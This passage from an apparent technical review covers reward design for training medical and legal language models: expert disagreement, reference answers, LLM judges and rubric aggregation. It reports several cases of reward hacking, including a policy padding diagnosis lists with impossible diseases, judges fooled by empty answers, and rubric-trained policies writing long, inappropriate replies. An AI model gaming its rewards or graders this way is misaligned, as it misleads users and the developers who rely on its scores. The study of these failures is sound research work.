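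In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) found that one of three Thai bar examiners graded three answers much more strictly than the other two did. The answers, about a company director's authority, reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decides the matter. The strict examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, while the others gave between 6 and 8. The official grading rules allow 0–1 points for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but do not cover this omission. A majority vote would discard the strict reading, and an average would produce a score of about 5, which none of the examiners supported. The three agreed fairly well on the other twelve answers. Three answers are a small sample, but none of the 26 AI judges that graded them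 reproduced the strict reading.

### Training with experts who disagree

One option is to keep only consensus criteria. The reward is then less likely to punish a legitimate view, but it may no longer distinguish good replies from ordinary ones. In a chart by OpenAI, seven of its models score between 88.7% and 96.5% on the consensus criteria and between 32.0% and 67.2% on all of HealthBench. When nearly every reply passes, many GRPO groups end in ties. Experts who agree on a criterion can also disagree about whether a reply meets it. All the HealthBench disagreements described above concerned consensus criteria.

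*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaced agreement among physicians with agreement among AI models. Three models proposed criteria for 5,166 training questions, and a fourth kept only the criteria that all three had proposed. The policy trained on these criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for policies trained on a single model's criteria. However, its score on a test of following instructions fell from 87.3 to 45.3, while the others stayed above 80. The three models may also share mistakes that a physician would notice.

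Developers can leave out disputed replies instead of disputed criteria. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had two AI judges rate each reply and set its advantage to zero if the ratings were far apart. This removed about 5% of replies. The policy then scored 0.347 on HealthBench, compared with 0.338 using the better judge alone and 0.307 using the average of the two ratings. If human experts gave the ratings, this rule would avoid penalizing a defensible minority answer, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

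Another option is to keep the distribution of votes, which researchers call soft labels. Suppose five physicians review three replies. Three approve reply A, two approve reply B, and nobody approves reply C. If these replies form one GRPO group, their advantages depend on how the developer turns votes into rewards:

| Reward rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a majority, otherwise 0 | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
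| Share of physicians who approve | +1.07 | +0.27 | −1.34 |
| 1 for at least two approvals, otherwise 0 | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |

Under majority vote, B scores as low as a reply that no physician would defend. Using the share of votes as the reward helps B only while the policy still writes replies like C. Once it stops, a group split equally between A and B gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, just as under majority vote. Dr. GRPO reduces these to +0.1 and −0.1 but still favours A. The rule requiring two approvals rewards A and B equally, but it would also reward a bad reply that two physicians approved by mistake.

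Most evidence for soft labels comes from classifiers, which learn to reproduce a distribution of votes, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize reward. Even for classifiers, the results are mixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, a model found 70.6% of the most disputed items with soft labels, up from 60.8% without them. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, soft labels did not significantly improve results on disputed posts, where about 70% of the model's predictions still matched the majority. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that with only a few votes per image, training on individual votes worked better than training on their average. HealthBench usually has two votes per case, too few to estimate a distribution.

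Developers can also supply the missing context, by adding the baby's age to the question or by writing separate criteria for each age. Borgohain and Mariathas' labels for uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical gain could be larger than that suggests. If missing context causes the extra splits in underspecified cases, supplying it could lower their split rate from 28.0% to 13.2%, and the rate across all labelled cases from about 19% to 13%. However, training a policy only on complete questions would not teach it to ask for details that real parents leave out.

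Finally, developers can grade by published guidelines. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because physicians set its criteria and weights without a transparent link to the evidence, and proposes generating criteria from guidelines instead. Anyone can then trace a disputed criterion to its source. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object that guidelines are also human summaries, often too coarse to show how a treatment's effects vary between patients. They recommend using real treatment outcomes. They also think medical AI should eventually help write guidelines, and that grading a model only by existing guidelines can't show whether it could improve on them.

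Knowing a guideline is also much easier than applying it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten models scored at least 0.975 out of 1 on guideline knowledge but between 0.182 and 0.447 on real laboratory cases. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) found that training a model to imitate the decision steps in guidelines made it follow them more closely but answer less accurately. Rewarding both the steps and the answer improved both. Law has authoritative texts too, but the Thai examiners disagreed even with the same statute, grading rules and model answer in front of them.

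## Grading against a reference answer

Collecting several expert opinions on every reply is expensive, so many developers obtain one good answer to each question and reward the policy for matching it. A program can test for an exact match, or a judge can decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Developers can also use a similarity score or the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer. All these methods work poorly when a question has several right answers.

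### Matching an answer key

Early medical experiments used exam questions because a program can compare the model's choice with the answer key. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on 10,178 questions from medical board exams. A reply earned 1 for the right option letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the required format. On new questions from the same source, the model did about as well as one trained to imitate the correct answers, but it scored about 8 percentage points higher on a different set of health questions.

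With so few options to choose from, the policy also learned the shortcut of stating an answer at the start of its reasoning and justifying it afterwards. When the researchers penalized this, it learned other wordings that still revealed the answer early.

One training question describes a woman, 22 weeks pregnant, with burning on urination. The reference answer is the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Grading by the letter of the chosen option works here because the exam's writers made sure the other options were worse. A doctor without a list of options might reasonably prescribe cefalexin or fosfomycin instead, and a program that compared drug names would mark both wrong.

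Legal exams allow the same check. In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Chinese multiple-choice law questions, with 0.9 points for the right answer, 0.1 for the right format, and up to 0.2 from a judge for reasoning that agreed with the standard solution. A correct choice with worthless reasoning could therefore earn 1.0, while good reasoning that led to the wrong choice earned at most 0.3. A program could also compare a predicted verdict with the court's actual verdict. But in a close case, another court might have decided the other way, so the policy could lose its reward despite a sound reading of the law.

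Exact matching can fail even when there is only one right answer, because people can write it in many ways. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

### Asking a judge whether two answers agree

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) selected 40,000 of 192,000 medical exam questions and had GPT-4o rewrite them without the answer options. Because answers could then be worded in different ways, they used GPT-4o to judge whether each one meant the same as the reference. A match earned a reward of 1, a mismatch 0.1, and a reply without any reasoning 0.

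The researchers checked 200 verdicts by hand. GPT-4o was right in 96.5% of those from the first stage of training and 94.5% from the second. A program that searched for the reference answer's exact wording was right in 70.5% and 74.5%, respectively. Reinforcement learning with the judge raised the smaller model's average score on medical tests from 59.8 to 63.9.

The method still needed questions with a single right answer, so Chen and colleagues discarded those with several correct answers and had GPT-4o remove ambiguous ones. Patients and clients often ask the kinds of questions this filtering removed.

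Removing the options can also make other answers correct. One rewritten question describes a 51-year-old man with a weakened, enlarged heart and an irregular heartbeat, and asks for the most likely cause. The reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a long-lasting fast rhythm that starts above the heart's main chambers. But the recording of his heart shows the textbook pattern of atrial fibrillation, which is one such rhythm. "Atrial fibrillation" is therefore a sound and more specific answer, but exact matching marks it wrong. A judge might accept or reject it, since the two terms are related but not synonyms.

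Suppose a GRPO group has four answers: two give "atrial fibrillation", one repeats the reference, and one wrongly gives blocked arteries as the cause. With exact matching, the matching answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Training then discourages "atrial fibrillation", the more informative diagnosis, as strongly as the wrong one.

A judge can also accept an answer that is too vague to be useful. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 74-year-old man with a growth in his airways. The correct diagnosis was MALT lymphoma, a cancer that usually grows slowly, but the paper's model first suggested "lymphoma (especially bronchial lymphoma)". If a judge counts this as a match, the policy gets no extra reward for a more precise answer. Lymphoma covers dozens of diseases.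 Some need chemotherapy at once, but doctors may simply monitor some patients with MALT lymphoma.

### Rewarding the position of the correct diagnosis

Hua and colleagues found that their judge, Qwen2.5-32B, tended to accept vague diagnoses. They were training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to diagnose diseases from tissue samples, using 959 Chinese cases. The smaller model reads the patient's history and a description of the sample, then lists up to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and requests further tests. After seeing the results, it gives a final diagnosis.

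The reward depends on where the correct diagnosis appears. If it is in position $i$ on a list of $n$ names, the policy earns

$$R_d = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}},$$

and if it is missing, the policy earns nothing. The setting $\tau$ controls how much the position and the length of the list matter:

| Place of the correct diagnosis | Reward at τ = 0.8 | Reward at τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
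| Only name on the list | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| First of ten | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Third of ten | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Hua and colleagues used a setting of 0.8 for cases with only the initial information. At that setting, seven extra names after a correct first guess lower the reward by only 0.02, so the policy can consider many diseases with little penalty. They used 1.5 for cases with test results, where the same seven names lower the reward by 0.08. The policy could also receive a bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that would distinguish between its suggestions, and it lost 0.5 for each formatting error.

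The policy exploited this reward by appending rare diseases to every list in case one was right, including diagnoses that were impossible for the patient's sex. GRPO may have made this worse. If three lists in a group of four miss the diagnosis and the fourth ranks it fourth out of ten, that list gets a reward of only 0.017. But if the other parts of the reward are equal, dividing by the standard deviation gives the list an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had ranked the diagnosis first.

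The policy also named broad categories that fit many diseases. The list that began with "lymphoma" had five names, so it would have earned 0.71 if the judge accepted the match.

To stop the model from padding its list of diagnoses, Hua and colleagues told the judge to check for any name that clearly contradicts the true diagnosis, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, or that refers to a disease that does not exist. A single such name makes the diagnosis reward −0.3, even if the list would otherwise have earned 0.71.

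To catch vague answers, the judge received a list of the diagnoses that doctors had considered and rejected in the original case. A suggestion that also fits most of these is too broad and receives the same penalty. For example, if the correct diagnosis were MALT lymphoma and the rejected diagnoses were follicular and mantle cell lymphoma, "lymphoma" would fit all three. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with such a list.

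The researchers tested the policy on 386 cases from other sources, using three stronger models as judges:

| Reward for the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis on first list | Correct final diagnosis | Average length of first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if on the list, otherwise 0 | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| By position, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| By position, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
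| By position, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

Changing $\tau$ between the stages improved the final diagnosis by almost 7 points over the simple reward, and the lists became shorter. The trained model's first lists were about as good as those of QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model whose first lists included the correct diagnosis in 63.6% of cases. The trained model's final diagnoses were still well behind QwQ-32B's, which were correct in 48.2% of cases.

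Hua and colleagues did not test the two repairs separately, so how much they contributed to these results is unknown. The repairs did not eliminate vague answers. In one case of Kaposi sarcoma, the trained model's first list of ten diagnoses included "metastatic tumor" but not Kaposi sarcoma. The test judges could also count "a close approximation" as correct and did not see the rejected alternatives, so the scores for first lists may include some vague matches. A human expert who graded 50 cases found the correct diagnosis on 68.0% of the lists, which makes it less likely that the scores are much too high.

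### Empty answers that earned credit

Some judges gave credit to answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy had begun to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept accepting them as matches for the reference.

The researchers then tested various judges with ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the judges' verdicts on 500 ordinary answers agreed with human verdicts.

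| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with humans on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. A developer who tested it only on ordinary answers would have missed the problem.

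Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM-7B, to resist the trick. They added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, all labelled wrong, to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. The judge became much harder to fool without losing accuracy on ordinary answers.

Hiding the question from the judge also helped in mathematics. It cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of open-ended questions. This is seldom an option for medical or legal advice, because the judge needs to know what the user asked.

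Training on known tricks may not protect a judge from new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a later study that searched for other tokens that judges wrongly reward. When researchers appended realistic tokens of this kind to responses, Llama-based judges wrongly accepted between 27.5% and 58% of them, and judges based on Qwen and Gemma accepted up to 23%. In 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems, the policy learned to exploit such a weakness on its own and collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

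### Similarity and probability

A similarity score gives partial credit and can work without a judge. The simplest kind counts shared words. Suppose the reference answer for a tenant is "Do not withhold rent before you have written to the landlord". The reply "Withhold rent before you have written to the landlord" gives the opposite advice, but it shares nine words with the reference and scores 0.90 on $F_1$. "Send the landlord a letter first and keep paying" is sound advice but scores 0.20.

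*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) proposes a measure that depends less on wording. The method shows the model its own answer and calculates how likely the model then is to produce the reference answer. If the two answers use different names for the same disease, the model's answer should make the reference likely. But if the model recommends cefalexin and the reference is nitrofurantoin, the model's answer may not make the reference any more likely, even though both drugs are reasonable.

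Other methods skip the policy's answer and score only its reasoning. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), the policy writes its reasoning $z$ for a question $x$, and the software replaces its final answer with the reference $a^\star$. The reward is

$$r = \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z),$$

the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the reference after that reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several variants. VeriFree uses the probability without the logarithm, and RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens and subtracts the score that the reference gets without the reasoning.

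The logarithm matters for long answers. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token reference a probability of 0.90, the whole reference has a probability of about 0.00003. Raising each token's probability to 0.91 adds only 0.00005 to that probability, but it adds 1.1 to the logarithm. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on mathematics problems with short answers, long proofs and general instructions. With long answers, the policy learned almost nothing from the plain probability. The logarithm worked in every setting, but on long answers it only matched ordinary training by imitation, and the policy's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

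These rewards need no judge, so a policy cannot earn them by fooling one. But they are high only when the reasoning leads to the reference answer. If the reference answer is that the tenant should write to the landlord, good reasoning for complaining to the housing authority makes that answer less likely and earns a low reward, so the policy learns the preference of whoever wrote the reference.

### What better references would contain

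Developers can write several acceptable answers to a question and reward a reply by how well it matches the closest one. For the pregnant patient, these answers could include nitrofurantoin, cefalexin and fosfomycin. Averaging the scores across references would work badly. If one reference advises the tenant to write to the landlord and another advises complaining to the housing authority, a reply that fully matches one and shares nothing with the other averages 0.5, the same as a muddled reply that half matches both.

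No list of reference answers will cover every good answer, so a mismatch is only partial evidence of a mistake. If half of a policy's replies are sound, and the references match 60% of those and none of the others, then 29% of the unmatched replies are still sound. A developer can check the unmatched replies against medical or legal sources instead of giving them all zero, or turn the reference into a rubric whose criteria a different good answer could also meet. T-Tech's reward for its support agent similarly gave some credit to well-supported answers that differed from the operator's.

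Hua and colleagues' use of rejected diagnoses could also work for advice. If the parent's baby is five weeks old, the reference answer might be to go to hospital now, and a rejected alternative might be to give paracetamol and call the doctor in the morning. "Get medical advice if you are worried" fits both, so a judge should not accept it as a match.

References also need a date and a jurisdiction. Cai and colleagues collected 1,700 questions from Chinese judicial exams held between 2015 and 2021 and kept 800 for testing. In January 2021, China's Civil Code replaced earlier laws on contracts, property, marriage and inheritance, so some of the older answers may no longer be correct. If each reference is labeled with its date and jurisdiction, developers can withdraw it when the law changes and use it only for questions from that jurisdiction. When the tenant does not name a country, the reference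 should include a question about which country it is or explain how the answer depends on the country.

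## Rubrics: writing the criteria and adding them up

A rubric, a tool borrowed from education, can give credit to a good reply that differs from the reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics for language models by how finely they divide quality. With a holistic rubric, the grader makes one overall judgement. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, and with an atomic rubric, the grader answers yes or no to each of many small statements. HealthBench's criteria are atomic. A developer who trains with such criteria also needs a rule for combining dozens of verdicts into one number.

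### Turning a reference answer into a rubric

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues gave language models about 20,000 medical questions with reference answers and asked them to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. Each criterion had to make sense to a non-expert without further reading. Each also had one of four labels: "Essential" for critical facts and safety checks, "Important" for key reasoning, "Optional" for helpful extras, or "Pitfall" for common mistakes.

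One question concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because a rapid full correction can cause complications. To add up the verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues gave each label a fixed value:

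| Criterion | Label | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the degree of acidity | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.8 |

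The reward is the total value of the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the value of the whole list, here 5.2. Suppose one reply correctly calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. If the judge accepts the working, the reply earns 2.4 points, a reward of 0.46. Another reply recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no calculation. It earns 2.5 points, a reward of 0.48. The two rewards are almost equal, although only the second reply is safe.

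Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the reply a single rating from 1 to 10. The first version of the paper compares these rewards on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with rubrics written by GPT-4o:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, without a rubric or reference answer | 0.249 |
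| Four generic criteria, summed | 0.247 |
| Criteria for each question, summed | 0.298 |
| Rating with the question's rubric | 0.319 |
| Rating with the reference answer | 0.316 |

The best rubric method improved on the plain rating by 28%. In the version published at the 2026 ICLR conference, Gunjal and colleagues report a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench. Their gain on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, fell from 13% in the first version to 7% in the published one.

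Much of the improvement probably comes from the information in the reference answer, since a judge that saw only the reference did about as well as one that saw the rubric. In later experiments, rubrics that o3-mini wrote with access to the reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics it wrote without them. But rubrics did help weaker judges. When Qwen-7B, a small model, was the judge, the policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% with plain ratings. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%.

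The labels made little difference. Policies scored 37.2% with full rubrics, 38.8% without the labels and 34.9% with only the Essential criteria. Leaving out the pitfalls had no effect. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, a task that often needs human experience.

### Physicians and lawyers as authors

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies. They note where a reply misses context, sounds too confident or should send the user to a doctor more directly, and their feedback becomes rubrics. OpenAI presents these rubrics as a way to measure progress and does not say whether they also supply training rewards. Physicians could not grade every reply during training, but they can influence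 training by writing criteria for a judge to apply.

In PRBench, lawyers wrote separate criteria for every question. With the help of legal experts, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, instead developed one set of standards for Chinese legal tasks. The experts listed what a good legal answer requires, then compared model answers with references to find faults that their list had missed. The result has three parts:

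- **Style** measures how closely the wording resembles 1,000 real court judgments. A program compares legal terms, emotive words, conjunctions, sentence lengths and common phrases.
- **Element** covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision. A judge scores each from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and the reward is the average.
- **Chain** covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning, and whether it repeats itself. A program checks these when the task prescribes the steps, and a judge does so otherwise.

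The rubrics often gave different answers the same score, so the researchers used the rubrics to build pairs of better and worse answers, then trained a reward model for each part on those pairs. These models can separate answers that tie under the rubric, but a developer can no longer trace a reward to particular criteria.

For each part, they trained one policy with the new reward model and another with a simpler reward. For Element and Chain, the simpler reward checked only the final answer. The Element policy trained with the new reward model averaged 66.7 across five legal tests, compared with 60.9 for the policy trained with the simpler reward and 60.6 for the imitation-trained model both started from. On Chain, the difference between the two policies was small (56.4 and 55.3). The policy trained with the simpler reward was better at predicting the right statute, 80.5 to 78.6.

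Style is the least suitable criterion for judging advice. Sentences in the court judgments average about 65 Chinese characters, so a short, plain letter to the tenant would lose credit because it is easy to read. T-Tech's customer support trial also showed that an answer can resemble a good example without solving the customer's problem.

Scale AI tried Rubrics as Rewards on a much smaller legal task, predicting who won a case and explaining why. The company trained a small model on 51 cases with a rubric written for law, and the model's accuracy on new cases rose from 71.79% to 79.49%. Scale AI reports 41 test cases, but the percentages match 28 and 31 correct answers out of 39. If there were 39, the model got three more cases right after training, too few to show much about legal training.

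Software can also derive criteria from an agent's own work. *LegalEvolver* (2026) compares more and less successful runs of a legal search agent and turns the differences into criteria for the agent's four search tools. The rubric reward supplements an outcome reward, and a run with no searches earns no rubric reward.

### Changing the criteria during training

A rubric can become less useful as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026), whose tasks include writing video scripts, tracked when all eight attempts at a task first received full credit on a criterion. More criteria reached this point as training went on, and a criterion that every attempt meets gives GRPO no basis for ranking them. At three points in training, the researchers trained one copy of the policy for 20 more steps with the old rubric and another with a revised one. The copy trained with the revised rubric wrote better scripts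 each time.

New faults can also appear that no criterion covers. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for these faults by comparing the current policy's replies with those of a reference policy and writing criteria from the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), the method adds the new criteria to a growing pool after software removes duplicates.

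The Chinese company Baichuan had this problem with its medical model M2. According to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), the policy learned to produce padding, defensive stock phrases and made-up details. The company blamed rubrics that depended only on the question and so gave the policy a fixed target. For the next model, M3, it kept a core set of criteria for each question and added a second set that changes during training:

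1. Software looks for flaws in replies that score well and drafts criteria against them.
2. Human experts check whether the drafts are clear and put safety first.
3. An approved criterion enters training only if many current replies violate it.
4. The criterion leaves the set once violations have almost disappeared over several rounds of training.

In the infant question, for example, the policy may have learned to add "contact a doctor" to every reply. An expert could then approve a criterion that penalizes the advice when the case doesn't warrant it. Retiring that criterion later would keep the reward focused on current problems, but the policy could start adding the advice again without losing reward, so developers would have to keep testing for faults they believed they had fixed.

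M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench's hard questions, ahead of GPT-5.2, but it also had new fact checks and a new training sequence, so it is unclear how much the changing criteria contributed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Baichuan's expert review should reduce that risk, but it takes physicians' time.

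### Higher scores, worse answers

New criteria do not help much if the policy can still make up for one serious failure with many small successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) argues that this happens when developers add up the verdicts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with about 30 criteria each, using the weighted sum as the reward. They then graded its replies on two measures. Rubric coverage, which most studies report, is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician consensus criteria, which played no part in training.

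Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average reply grew from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. In one test conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", and the policy's 10,890-character reply failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion requires advice to seek care that is urgent enough without being alarmist or lost in a long text. The other requires the reply either to ask for the missing facts or to explain how the advice depends on them.

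The researchers tested several other explanations:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
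| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shortening the replies by 42% barely helped. The KL penalty for drifting from the original model restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning.

The choice of judge does not explain the drop either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced these scores, belongs to a different model family from the training judge and agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with each other. Scores from GPT-5.6-luna, a harsher grader, also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. Scores from a judge in the training judge's own family fell less, from 78.0 to 69.8. When comparing pairs of replies without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's reply in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

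The length test is less conclusive than the others because the shortened replies were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Every reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-4B that kept appropriateness above 45 averaged fewer than 5,000 characters per reply. Length may therefore contribute to the harm, even if lowering the limit alone does not undo it.

### Testing the reward before training

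The researchers also showed that the problem is visible before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test added only 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9. These last two effects are no larger than noise, since rewording an answer without changing its meaning added 1.1 points.

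A reply could therefore score more than 6 points higher after losing its key advice and gaining a medical term. A summed reward credits each criterion separately, regardless of difficulty. If the decision to send a patient to hospital and a reminder to drink water have equal weights, the policy can earn the second reward much more easily. GRPO then reinforces replies that contain many such reminders. A developer could run this editing test on a new rubric in an afternoon, before paying for a training run.

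### The sum and the grouped reward

In the summed reward, $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the criterion's weight:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

A criterion with a negative weight describes something the reply should avoid. Clipping turns any negative total into 0, so a useless reply and a harmful one can receive the same reward. Baichuan-M3's formula avoids this by shifting and rescaling the total so that only the worst possible reply scores 0.

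The study's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the reply satisfies all of it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the reply meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. For groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|.$$

The product is 1 if every $q_i$ in the group is 1, and a single failure makes it 0.

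Suppose ten equally weighted criteria are split into groups of three, three and four. One criterion in the last group requires an emergency referral. Answer A meets every criterion except that one. Answer B meets every criterion in the first and last groups but none in the second.

| Answer | First group | Second group | Last group | Summed reward | Grouped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
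| B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A scores higher than B when the criteria are summed, but lower when they are grouped. If GRPO compared only these two answers, switching from summing to grouping would change A's advantage from +1 to −1, and training would discourage A, which lacks the referral.

Under grouping, the policy also gains the most reward from learning to meet the criterion in a group that it misses most often. Suppose the policy includes the referral 20% of the time and meets each of the other three criteria in the last group 90% of the time, independently. Under the sum, going from never meeting a criterion to always meeting it adds 0.1 to the expected reward, whichever criterion it is. Under grouping, the same change adds $0.4 \times 0.9^3 = 0.29$ for the referral but only $0.4 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.2 = 0.065$ for any of the others.

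However, grouping can be too strict. A reply that misses one minor criterion in each group scores 0.7 when the criteria are summed and 0 when they are grouped. If A had included the referral but missed a criterion in the same group for reminding the patient to drink water, its grouped reward would still be 0.6.

### Could larger weights do the same?

A developer could keep the sum and give the referral more weight. In the example, with the other nine weights at 1, B overtakes A only if the referral's weight is above 3. At exactly 3, both answers score 0.75. In the experiment that failed to improve appropriateness, the researchers multiplied the weights of critical criteria by 3, so a much larger multiple might still work. To choose that multiple, someone would have to decide how many minor points should outweigh a missed emergency, and it may be that no number of them should.

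Weights can also fail to have their intended effect. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. If such a judge's score rises by 25 points when a reply mentions fluids but by only 5 when it conveys the right urgency, mentioning fluids counts five times as much, even if the two criteria have equal weights. In their data, scores for met and unmet criteria differed by about 22 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria.

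Giving every criterion the same range lowered the share of answer groups that Mistral-7B's scores ranked entirely correctly, from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because stretching a small difference also stretches its random error. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers.

### Failure clauses and the results of grouping

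ProRubric has a model sort each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the reply contains. These clauses cover faults that no criterion mentions, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, adding an unnecessary, risky medical test now lowered the reward by 5.8 points. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points, and naming an item raised it by the same amount.

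One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | The group fails if the reply, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | does not recommend urgent evaluation, or omits the advice not to eat or drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | names only harmless causes |
| Expected examinations | 36 | omits CT scans of both areas |
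| Clear communication | 20 | uses jargon without explaining it |

Each group's weight is the sum of the original weights of its criteria, so the possible causes count twice as much as the emergency. A reply that sends the patient to hospital at once but doesn't mention food and drink gets no credit for the emergency group. Physicians might want to change both outcomes, which are easier to see in four groups than in 32 separate criteria.

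The researchers compared ProRubric with other ways of combining the same checklists:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
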